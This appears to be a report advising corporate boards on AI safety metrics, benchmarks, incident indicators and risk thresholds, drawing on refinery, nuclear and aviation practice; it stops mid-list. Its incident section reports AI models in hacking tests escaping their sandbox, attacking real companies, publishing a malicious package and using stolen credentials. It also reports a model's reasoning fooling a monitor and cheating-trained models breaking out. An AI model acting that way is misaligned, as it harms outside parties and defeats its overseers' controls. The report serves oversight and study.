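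Frontier AI developers do far more than fix one fault between models. The old model's record is probably some guide to the new one, but nobody knows how much carries over. The new model can also do things that its predecessor couldn't. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, attributes the low present risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited capabilities. If a model has a clean record because it wasn't capable of causing a disaster, that record is no reason to trust a more capable model.

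Finally, the tests have to resemble real use. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that people had put to chatbots. On two measures of similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as close to one another as to the real questions. Most of those questions were innocent, so this doesn't show that the tests are unlike real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to use instead. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

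Even when tests match real use exactly, they cover far fewer uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use small tests to predict failures in much wider use. They estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether the model failed. This included prompts that the model almost always refused. A few prompts accounted for much of the risk. As the researchers added prompts, the highest of these probabilities rose in a regular pattern, so they could extend the trend to a much larger number of uses.

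In one study that used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is better than just noting that no failures occurred in testing, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a board deciding on a release. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and attackers have good reason to use different ones.

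A record can also be clean because nobody looked hard enough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial's staff looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long. Directors can ask the same questions about a model. A developer that reads one conversation in 10,000 will miss most failures unless users report them.

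### When a few events carry most of the harm

The argument so far has treated all failures as equally severe, but in many fields a few events do most of the damage. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) examined accidents at nuclear power plants. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, with an expected cost of $170 billion, accounted for about 60% of the total cost. Leaving it out would cut the average cost per accident by more than half.

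The usual model for such losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss greater than *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^α. The smaller the exponent α, the heavier the tail. A 60% share for the largest accident corresponds to an α of 0.4. Accidents above $10 billion would then be about 40% as common as accidents above $1 billion. With losses ten times as large and about 40% as frequent, each tenfold step up in size adds about four times as much expected damage as the step below it. The long-run average therefore depends mainly on the largest possible accidents, which may not have happened yet. This estimate of α is uncertain because it depends largely on one accident.

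AI losses may be developing in the same way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, argues that incidents are becoming rarer for a given amount of use while the largest losses are growing. It contrasts an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with a later lawsuit alleging that false claims by Google's AI search feature cost a solar company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Two cases can't establish a trend, but a hypothetical example shows why such a trend should worry a board.

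Suppose a developer has 1,000 small incidents a year, which do $10,000 of damage each, and a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million from the small incidents and $100 million from the disaster. The next year, the incidents halve and the chance of disaster doubles, so the total expected damage rises from $110 million to $205 million. But there is a 99.98% chance that no disaster happens that year, in which case the directors would see recorded damage fall by 50%.

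Nuclear regulators have long dealt with this problem. As *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out, they require several layers of protection, backup systems and continuous checks on the assumptions behind the safety case, rather than judging a plant by its average outcome.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A developer can run its model on a safety benchmark before release instead of waiting for accidents. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks that yields a score, and anyone with access to the model and the questions can repeat the test. It is less clear whether a better score means a safer model.

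In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that many safety scores rose simply because models were becoming more capable. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of abilities such as mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. The researchers gave each model a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results on which the models differ most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

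They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
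| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −87.5% |

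The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so TruthfulQA and ETHICS correlated more closely with the capability ranking than a typical pair of capability tests did with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks had this problem. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

Two measures with the same purpose can give different results because their formulas differ. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5% with the models' accuracy, because its formula also rewards correct answers. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

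An improvement can be real even when a benchmark's scores correlate highly with general ability. Users are better off with a model that repeats fewer misconceptions, whatever the reason. But a board can't credit the safety team with the gain until it has compared the model with others of similar ability. It also can't assume that the overall danger has fallen, since the more capable models in the study were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone make a weapon. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues noted, since even random scores would have a correlation of about zero.

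### Do benchmarks measure what they claim?

The models in *Safetywashing* are now old, but later researchers have found wider problems by asking whether benchmarks have construct validity, meaning that a benchmark's score reflects the quality it is named for.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, covering abilities as well as safety. About 78% of the articles defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Only 53% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

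Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a board watching for a trend may not be able to tell a real change from chance. Kaur calculates that a test the size of AdvBench would miss a fall in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5% more than three-quarters of the time. Detecting it reliably would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

Safety benchmarks also cover a narrow range of dangers. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% tested only risks their designers already knew about. Just two looked for entirely unforeseen risks. About 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass or fail results, and only 36 distinguished between degrees of harm. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative, but such benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring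 heavy-tailed harm, partly because a pass rate can improve while the remaining failures become more dangerous.

Benchmarks with similar names can also disagree. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the tests by what they were supposed to measure. Tests of the same ability usually ranked the models similarly, but tests of the same safety quality often did not. For bias and for refusing harmful requests, the correlations between tests were frequently close to zero or negative. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject.

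A bias test can partly measure how well a model reasons. In one question from the bias test BBQ, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their results on reasoning tests than with their results on other bias tests, yet BBQ is often the only bias test for which developers report results on new commercial models.

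Desai and colleagues acknowledge that weak agreement doesn't prove the tests are bad. Bias may be several different things, and each test may measure one of them well. Boards still have a problem, because a developer that can choose its benchmark can often get the rank it wants. Averaging the benchmarks doesn't solve this, because an average can hide a fall in any one score when the scores don't move together. HELM Safety, for example, combines five benchmarks into one number that people commonly read as a measure of a model's safety, according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026).

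Some tests do measure something distinct. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and that tests of these two tendencies clearly distinguished them. A board should see both results together, since a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the test of harmful requests.

People who build safety benchmarks recognise some of these limits. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five of them and found that the benchmarks were less useful for evaluating products in use than intended, partly because human raters struggled to agree on questions of safety. Five interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but disagreement among raters would limit any score that depends on their judgment.

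### What directors can conclude

A test that finds no failures supports a claim about one version of a model, one kind of failure and one way of looking for it. For AdvBench, that claim would be, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on fewer than one in 174 requests of that kind, if the prompts are independent. This is more useful than reporting that testers saw no harmful answers, because directors can multiply the bound by the number of such requests they expect and decide whether they could accept up to that many failures.

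Calculating the bound requires knowing exactly how many trials there were and what counted as one. Kaur looked for this information in nine public documents from AI developers and found exact counts of both failures and trials for only one result, which was 4 harmful outcomes in 328 prompts for Anthropic's Claude 2. But the testers had collected five answers to each prompt, so a reader couldn't work out how often a single answer was harmful.

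Directors can also ask how often the same testers succeed against a model known to be dangerous. Suppose a team of experts would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A single failed attempt would then be nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 answers with no failures to provide equally strong evidence about a failure rate of one in 1,000. But if the experts would break safe and unsafe models equally often, a failed attempt provides no evidence that the model is safe.

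A good benchmark score usually supports a narrower conclusion than the benchmark's name suggests. If the questions and scoring haven't changed, and the gain is larger than chance would produce, the new model does better on those questions than the old one. If it also beats other models of similar capability, the board can reasonably credit safety work for the gain. A bad score is a reason to investigate. A single harmful answer that testers can reproduce proves that the model can give it, however many tests it passed earlier.

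A long record of heavy use can put a tight limit on the rate of common harms that the company would have noticed, but a much looser one on the chance of a disaster. Even if the ten releases at the start were independent and equally risky, their clean record would rule out only a chance of disaster above about 26% per release. Showing that the chance was below 0.4% would take roughly 750 releases without a disaster.

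## Outcome and early-warning indicators of safety

Disasters are rare, so directors have to judge the danger from more common events. Outcome indicators, also called lagging indicators, are counts of smaller harms that have already happened. Early-warning indicators, also called leading indicators, are signs that safeguards are weakening before anyone gets hurt. At an oil refinery, the number of chemical leaks is an outcome indicator, and the number of safety valves overdue for inspection is an early-warning indicator.

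### What BP's leaders watched

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an independent review panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The Baker Panel found that BP had judged the safety of its US refineries mainly by injury rates (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). BP took improvement in those rates as evidence that it was also controlling the risk of explosions.

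Most refinery injuries come from falls, vehicle accidents and similar mishaps that hurt one person at a time. Explosions come from corroded pipes, faulty alarms and excess pressure. A company can lower its injury rate by preventing many falls without fixing any of the faults that cause explosions, and explosions are so rare that in most years they add nothing to the rate.

BP also had figures that were closer to the danger:

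| Texas City refinery | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks and other unplanned releases | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| Overdue inspections | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 |

Releases rose by 52% in two years. Almost 1,800 inspections were still overdue in 2004, and that total left out whole piping systems, which the refinery didn't track. But the refinery had reported 8,050 overdue inspections in 2000, so a director who followed only this early-warning indicator would have seen a fall of more than three-quarters.

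Little of this reached the directors. In 2003 BP's safety staff told a board committee that they would monitor releases and overdue inspections, but their next annual report to the committee included neither. Managers also combined the refineries' figures as they reported them upward, so senior executives no longer saw results for each refinery. BP had already acknowledged, after three accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, that injury rates could give a false sense of security.

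Even the inspection figures weren't comparable between refineries. At the end of 2005, Toledo reported 1,803 overdue pipe inspections and Carson about 360. But Toledo counted each point where staff measured a pipe's thickness, while Carson counted whole piping systems, each with many such points. Cherry Point reported almost no overdue inspections, yet the panel's consultants found several vessels and numerous pipes there that were overdue for inspection.

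The Baker Panel recommended that BP's managers and directors track a combined set of outcome and early-warning indicators. It also asked BP to help the industry agree on a common set.

### The oil industry's four tiers

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, issued such a set in April 2010. It built on definitions that CCPS, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, had published in 2007. API's *Recommended Practice 754* sorts indicators into four tiers, from serious releases down to routine safety work:

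1. **Tier 1** covers unplanned releases with serious consequences, such as a death, an evacuation of the neighbourhood or a costly fire. A large enough release counts even if it harms nobody, and the limit is lower for more dangerous substances.
2. **Tier 2** covers releases with lesser consequences or in smaller amounts.
3. **Tier 3** covers challenges to the safety systems. Examples in iFactory's *Process Safety Leading Indicators API RP 754 Tier 1 to 4*, a software vendor's guide, include pressure beyond a safe limit and an inspection that finds equipment outside the permitted range.
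4. **Tier 4** covers how well staff carry out the work that keeps the plant safe. Missed inspections, late repairs and incomplete training belong here.

A single pipe can be involved in events at all four tiers. Staff miss an inspection (Tier 4), then find at a later one that the pipe wall is too thin (Tier 3). Nobody replaces the pipe, and it leaks slightly (Tier 2) before bursting and starting a fire (Tier 1).

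Companies express the top two tiers as the number of events per 200,000 hours worked, roughly the hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. A site with two Tier 1 events in 4 million working hours has a rate of 0.1. Because the denominator is hours worked, the rate doubles if the site automates half its jobs and has the same two events.

API standardised the definitions for Tiers 1 and 2 so that companies could report them publicly, but left each company to define its own Tier 3 and 4 indicators for internal use. A board can therefore compare its company with competitors on past releases, but usually not on early warnings.

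### Colours that trigger a response

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission attaches consequences to its safety indicators. Since 2000, nuclear plant owners have reported a set of figures every quarter, and the commission has rated each one green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing concern.

One indicator is the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, a little less than a year's running time. Up to 3 is green, above 3 is white, above 6 is yellow and above 25 is red. A plant with four such shutdowns in 8,000 hours has a rate of 4 ÷ 8,000 × 7,000 = 3.5, so it is rated white. The commission's inspectors grade the problems they find in the same four colours. A plant with only green results gets routine inspections. Worse results lead to extra inspections, which increase in stated steps, and the commission can ultimately order a plant to shut down.

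The boundaries between colours work as risk thresholds, and a corporate board could set similar ones for its own indicators. The system's weakness is that it covers only the problems its designers chose to measure. The indicators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had been green before workers found in March 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining still held back the high-pressure cooling water.

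### Do small failures predict large ones?

Early-warning indicators are useful only if they are related to the harm directors fear. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that for every major workplace injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would reduce large ones in proportion.

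The evidence since then is mixed. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 US mining sites and found that sites with more of the less serious injuries were also more likely to have a death. But Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000) found that large US airlines with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, lower passenger death rates. There were few fatal crashes, so this pattern could be chance. It could also mean that careful airlines recorded more of their incidents.

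A likely explanation for much of the disagreement is that small failures predict large ones when they have the same causes. Linda Bellamy (2015) similarly found in Dutch accident records that minor accidents were informative about major ones involving the same hazard. At Texas City, leaks and explosions both came from failures to keep dangerous materials inside the equipment, while falls mostly didn't. This is a reason to choose indicators by working backwards from a particular disaster. API's lower tiers are much harder to test across the industry, because companies define them differently and keep the results private.

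### What the law expects of directors

In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them about critical risks, and must not knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders who sue must show that directors acted in bad faith, which is difficult because a disaster alone doesn't prove bad faith.

The leading recent case on board oversight is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the shareholders' complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received worrying test results that never reached the board. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed. It reasoned that food safety was critical to a company that made only ice cream,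 and that employees' compliance with food regulations didn't show that the directors were overseeing food safety.

A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people. The complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public-relations problem. The Blue Bell case settled for $60 million and the Boeing case for $237.5 million, so no court decided at trial whether the directors had broken their duty.

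The duty requires a working system, which is a much lower standard than having good indicators. BP is a British company, but its board would probably have met the Delaware minimum, since a committee received safety reports every year. Delaware judges have been more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring breaches of the law than for misjudging business risks. In 2022 one judge dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers, partly because the shareholders hadn't shown that the company broke any law. New AI safety laws may therefore expose the directors of frontier AI developers to more such claims.

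### Anthropic's incidents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that testers had asked models to break into a fictional target and had told them that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them with access.

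In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised the target was real.

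On September 9 Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. How many incidents a director would have seen depends on the counting rule:

| Counting rule | July 30 | September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents, as Anthropic grouped them | 3 | 4 |
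| Test runs in which a model broke into a real system | 6 | 7 |
| Such runs per million records searched | 43 | 0.015 |
| Incidents that Anthropic classed as alignment failures | 0 | at least 3 |
| Incidents that California required it to report | 0 | 0 |

The second column reflects Anthropic's wider search and changed explanation, not new misbehaviour after July 30. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model itself behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless.

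The rate per million records fell almost 3,000-fold because the larger search included vast numbers of records from work that was unlikely to produce a break-in. Dividing by every transcript would make almost any problem look negligible. The relevant denominator for judging how well the company contains its models during hacking tests is the number of tests in which a model could have reached the internet.

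The incidents also took months to find. A report to the board at the end of June would have shown none, although the January incident and at least one from April had already happened. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed anything either.

### Warnings before the break-ins

Anthropic had information similar to the lower tiers of the oil industry's scheme. It generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, and only afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This is comparable to a missed inspection. By spring, staff were also producing training environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on, faster than they could check them. During a month-long freeze that began in April, they flagged more than 10% of these environments for faults, some of which let a model earn a high score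 by cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

An experiment gives some reason to think these faults matter. Researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several released models, misbehaved less. This is better evidence of a shared cause than most industries have for their early-warning indicators. But every environment in the experiment was faulty, so directors can't use the result to judge how worried to be if the share of faulty environments in real training rises from 10% to 12%.

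Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of behaviour this severe. Anthropic has since built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The board can track this rate from model to model, provided that the scenario stays the same and developers don't train on it.

### What California requires companies to report

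Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office. These include death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

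A state official told lawmakers in August that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reported. The law didn't cover Anthropic's incidents either. One reason is that it excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Lawmakers had also narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In the oil industry's terms, SB 53 requires little more than Tier 1 reporting, so a developer with no reportable incidents may still have had several serious break-ins.

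The state must publish anonymised summaries of the reports each year, starting by January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, so directors won't be able to use them to compare their company with a named competitor. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Directors could ask for the same summary with almost no extra work for the company.

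The definition of a reportable incident may soon change. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for proposals to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The recommendations he released on November 18 include wider incident reporting (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). If lawmakers adopt them, a company's count of reported incidents could rise from zero without any change in its models.

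### Why more reports can be good news

The number of incidents on record is roughly the true number multiplied by the share that the company detects. Suppose a developer's models try to get around its controls 200 times in one year and its monitors catch 10% of the attempts, so 20 are recorded. The next year there are only 100 attempts, but better monitors catch 40% of them, so the number reported to directors doubles to 40 even though the true number has halved.

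They can correct for this by estimating the detection rate. Staff could secretly stage 50 attempts during the year and see how many the monitors catch. If the monitors catch 20, the detection rate is about 40%, and the 40 real incidents on record suggest a true total of about 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. This total will be too low if real attempts are harder to spot than staged ones, which is likely when a model is trying to hide. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated.

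### Watching AI do AI research

Developers increasingly use AI models to write code, run experiments and check results for the next generation of models, so people may understand and supervise less of the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics to track this change. Five seem most useful to a board.

The easiest metric to collect is a list of what AI systems may do without human approval, such as starting a training run or changing code that customers rely on, because companies have to set these permissions anyway. But the list doesn't show whether people review the remaining actions properly before approving them. A second metric is a survey of how much AI influenced high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model. The company could add the survey to its existing approval forms once it has agreed which decisions count as high-stakes,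 but staff may understate their reliance on AI.

The other metrics need more engineering. A company can test its monitors by directing a model to sabotage research in a realistic copy of the company's systems and recording the share of attempts the monitors catch. It can also count real attempts by AI systems to subvert research, for example by hiding a fault or manipulating a test. The Anthropic break-ins might not count, because the models attacked outsiders and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The most demanding metric is the share of AI-produced work later found to have defects, because the company must label which work came from AI, record how carefully people reviewed it, and wait for faults to appear.

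Chan and colleagues grade the feasibility of each metric but don't estimate its cost. A rough calculation suggests that cost needn't be the main obstacle. If engineers spent two hours checking each of 1,000 AI-written code changes a quarter, at $250 an hour, the checks would cost $500,000, or about 0.003% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Building the monitoring tools would cost more. Secrecy may be a bigger problem, because four of the five metrics could expose weaknesses or strategy if published. Directors can see their own company's confidential figures, but they would have few from other companies to compare them with.

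These metrics are more useful when read together. A rise in AI's influence on major decisions is more worrying if defects are rising too. Many of the 14 metrics measure automation that has already happened, so a board that waits for a clear trend may have little time left to respond.

### An illustrative set for a board

The indicators below are illustrative, and no company or regulator has adopted this set. The action thresholds are invented starting points, which a board would revise after a few quarters of data.

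| Indicator and definition | Denominator | Who collects it | Change that prompts action | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Break-ins** (outcome): runs in which a model enters an outside system without permission | Runs in which a model could reach the internet | Security team, with an outside evaluator checking a sample | Any new case | A wider search finds more old cases |
| **Time to discovery** (outcome): days between an incident and its detection | Incidents found that quarter | Security team | Any incident that took more than 30 days to find | Incidents that nobody has found don't count |
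| **Monitor detection rate** (early warning): staged sabotage attempts that monitors catch | All staged attempts, by type | Testers who don't run the monitors | A fall of 10 percentage points, or one severe attempt missed | Real attempts may be harder to spot |
| **Containment failures** (early warning): test environments that fail a check for unintended internet access | Environments checked before use | Infrastructure team, with outside spot checks | Any failure where testers have switched safeguards off | The check may miss unknown escape routes |
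| **Faulty training environments** (early warning): environments that reward cheating or don't work | Environments reviewed | Quality team, with a second reviewer for dismissed warnings | A rise in two successive quarters | Stricter review raises the figure, and careless review lowers it |
| **Overdue safety fixes** (early warning): repairs past their deadline, by severity | All open safety repairs | Internal audit | Any severe repair more than 30 days late | Managers can extend deadlines or close repairs too soon |
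| **Defects after review** (early warning): serious faults in AI-written code that reviewers had approved | Random sample of approved AI-written changes | Engineers from another team | A doubling within a quarter | Recent work looks better because faults take time to appear |
| **Unapproved powers** (early warning): high-risk actions that AI systems may take without human approval | All actions on an agreed high-risk list | Security team | Any addition | People may approve the other actions without reading them |

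## Risk thresholds and risk reports

Most of the action thresholds in the illustrative set mark when a board should investigate. Directors can also use thresholds to control releases. For example, they could bar managers from releasing a model able to carry out a serious cyberattack unless its safeguards stop nearly all attempts to misuse it that way. They could write similar rules for biological weapons and for models that resist human control. Because a model must satisfy every rule, the directors don't have to combine the dangers into one safety score.

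Directors have to set risk thresholds before they see a model's results, or managers can argue that this particular model is safe enough. Pass-or-fail thresholds also lose information, since a model that barely passes gets the same result as one that passes easily.

### What a threshold can limit

A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, such as helping someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. A probability threshold is a limit on the estimated chance of a harm of a given size, such as a 1% chance a year of an attack that does $1 billion of damage. A safeguard threshold is the weakest protection a developer will accept, such as filters that block 97.5% of staged attacks.

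*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses "risk threshold" only for limits on estimated harm. Koessler and colleagues consider these the best kind of limit in principle because they concern the harm itself. Capabilities are easier to test, but the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. For example, a model might be tolerable if only 50 trusted companies can use it but not if anyone can.

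Lawmakers have relied on an even less direct indicator of risk, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. Koessler and colleagues think training computation works as an initial filter for which models to examine, but not as a basis for deciding whether to release one.

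### How aviation and nuclear regulators set their numbers

Under US aviation guidance, a failure that would prevent an airliner from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this figure from accident records, as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's certification guidance explains. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That made one such accident per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and they assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible faults that could destroy it. Each fault therefore gets a hundredth of the allowance:

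(1 ÷ 10,000,000) ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000

The first two figures came from experience, and the 100 was a convenient assumption.

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. An American's chance of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal allows about 5 in 10 million. Nobody can measure a rate that low at a single plant, so the commission's staff also use a limit of one case of reactor core damage per 10,000 years of operation, which engineers can estimate more easily. AI developers could similarly use capability thresholds as a more testable substitute for a limit on deaths.

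Britain's nuclear regulator uses two limits for the yearly chance that a plant kills a member of the public. It considers a chance above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and a chance below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

In the middle band, managers must reduce risk even when doing so costs more than the expected benefit, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. In the earlier example, a three-month delay cost $2 billion and cut the chance of disaster by 0.3 percentage points. If the disaster would do $500 billion of damage, the delay prevents an expected loss of $1.5 billion, so on a simple comparison the company should release the model now. But if the board counts a cost as grossly disproportionate only when it is more than three times the benefit,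 managers must spend up to $4.5 billion to prevent that loss, so they must delay. Unlike the single safety floor discussed earlier, the band also gives managers a reason to keep reducing risk below the upper limit.

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. This has produced some agreement on the acceptable risk to one person, which many regulators set at 1 in a million a year. Regulators agree far less about large accidents. The acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference. A board looking for a limit to apply to AI disasters can therefore find precedents for very different limits.

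### Should AI have such numbers?

Koessler and colleagues argue that a fixed risk limit makes it harder for a company to see an estimate and then decide it is acceptable. The limit also ties the estimate to an action, so managers can't commission a risk study and then ignore it, and it leaves engineers free to find the cheapest way to comply.

A common limit could also make a developer's spending more consistent. With separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology, a developer may unintentionally accept very different chances of harm. If both thresholds are based on the same limit on expected deaths, the developer is more likely to spend money where it saves the most lives. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could get this benefit from risk estimates without setting a limit.

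Their main objection to probability thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. Aviation regulators could work from millions of flight hours and a history of crashes. AI developers have had few serious incidents, and the earlier calculations showed that a clean record is weak evidence of safety. A strict limit also gives managers a motive to produce low estimates, which are easy to defend when the risk is so uncertain.

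One remedy is to have different assessors estimate different parts of the problem, so that none of them can easily steer the final answer. For a biological attack, one might estimate the chance that an attacker obtains the materials, and another the chance of successful release. But small errors multiply when the estimates are combined. If five steps each have a 50% chance of success, the whole attack has a 3.1% chance. If every assessor estimates 30% instead, the chance falls to 0.24%, about 13 times lower.

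Someone also has to decide how much harm to accept in return for AI's benefits, and people disagree deeply about this. Koessler and colleagues argue that developers already make this choice each time they release a model. A numerical threshold would at least let the public see what the developers chose.

A further difficulty is choosing the baseline, the scenario against which a developer measures the risk its model adds. Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is 0.1% if no developer releases a model with a certain capability and 0.6% if at least one does. Once five developers have released such models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would not lower the risk, even though together they have raised it by half a percentage point. Koessler and colleagues warn that, for this reason, developers may all behave recklessly if they include their competitors' expected models in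 the baseline.

For now, they recommend that companies base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds. Probability thresholds should help set those capability thresholds and may also inform decisions directly, but in both cases they should be only one consideration among several. An estimate above the limit might require managers to notify the board or run more tests, instead of automatically stopping a release. This suits directors well because an estimate too rough to justify a $2 billion decision by itself can still justify a discussion.

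### Pairing danger with safeguards

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) connects the three kinds of threshold. The developer first decides how much risk it will tolerate. It then chooses a key risk indicator, which tracks how dangerous the model is, and a key control indicator, which tracks how well the protections work. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching one. If it can't, the developer holds back the model.

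Here is how a board might apply this to cyberattacks. Every number is invented.

1. **Tolerance.** The directors accept no more than 0.01 expected attacks a year that use the company's model and do over $1 billion of damage. This is about a 1% chance of one such attack a year.
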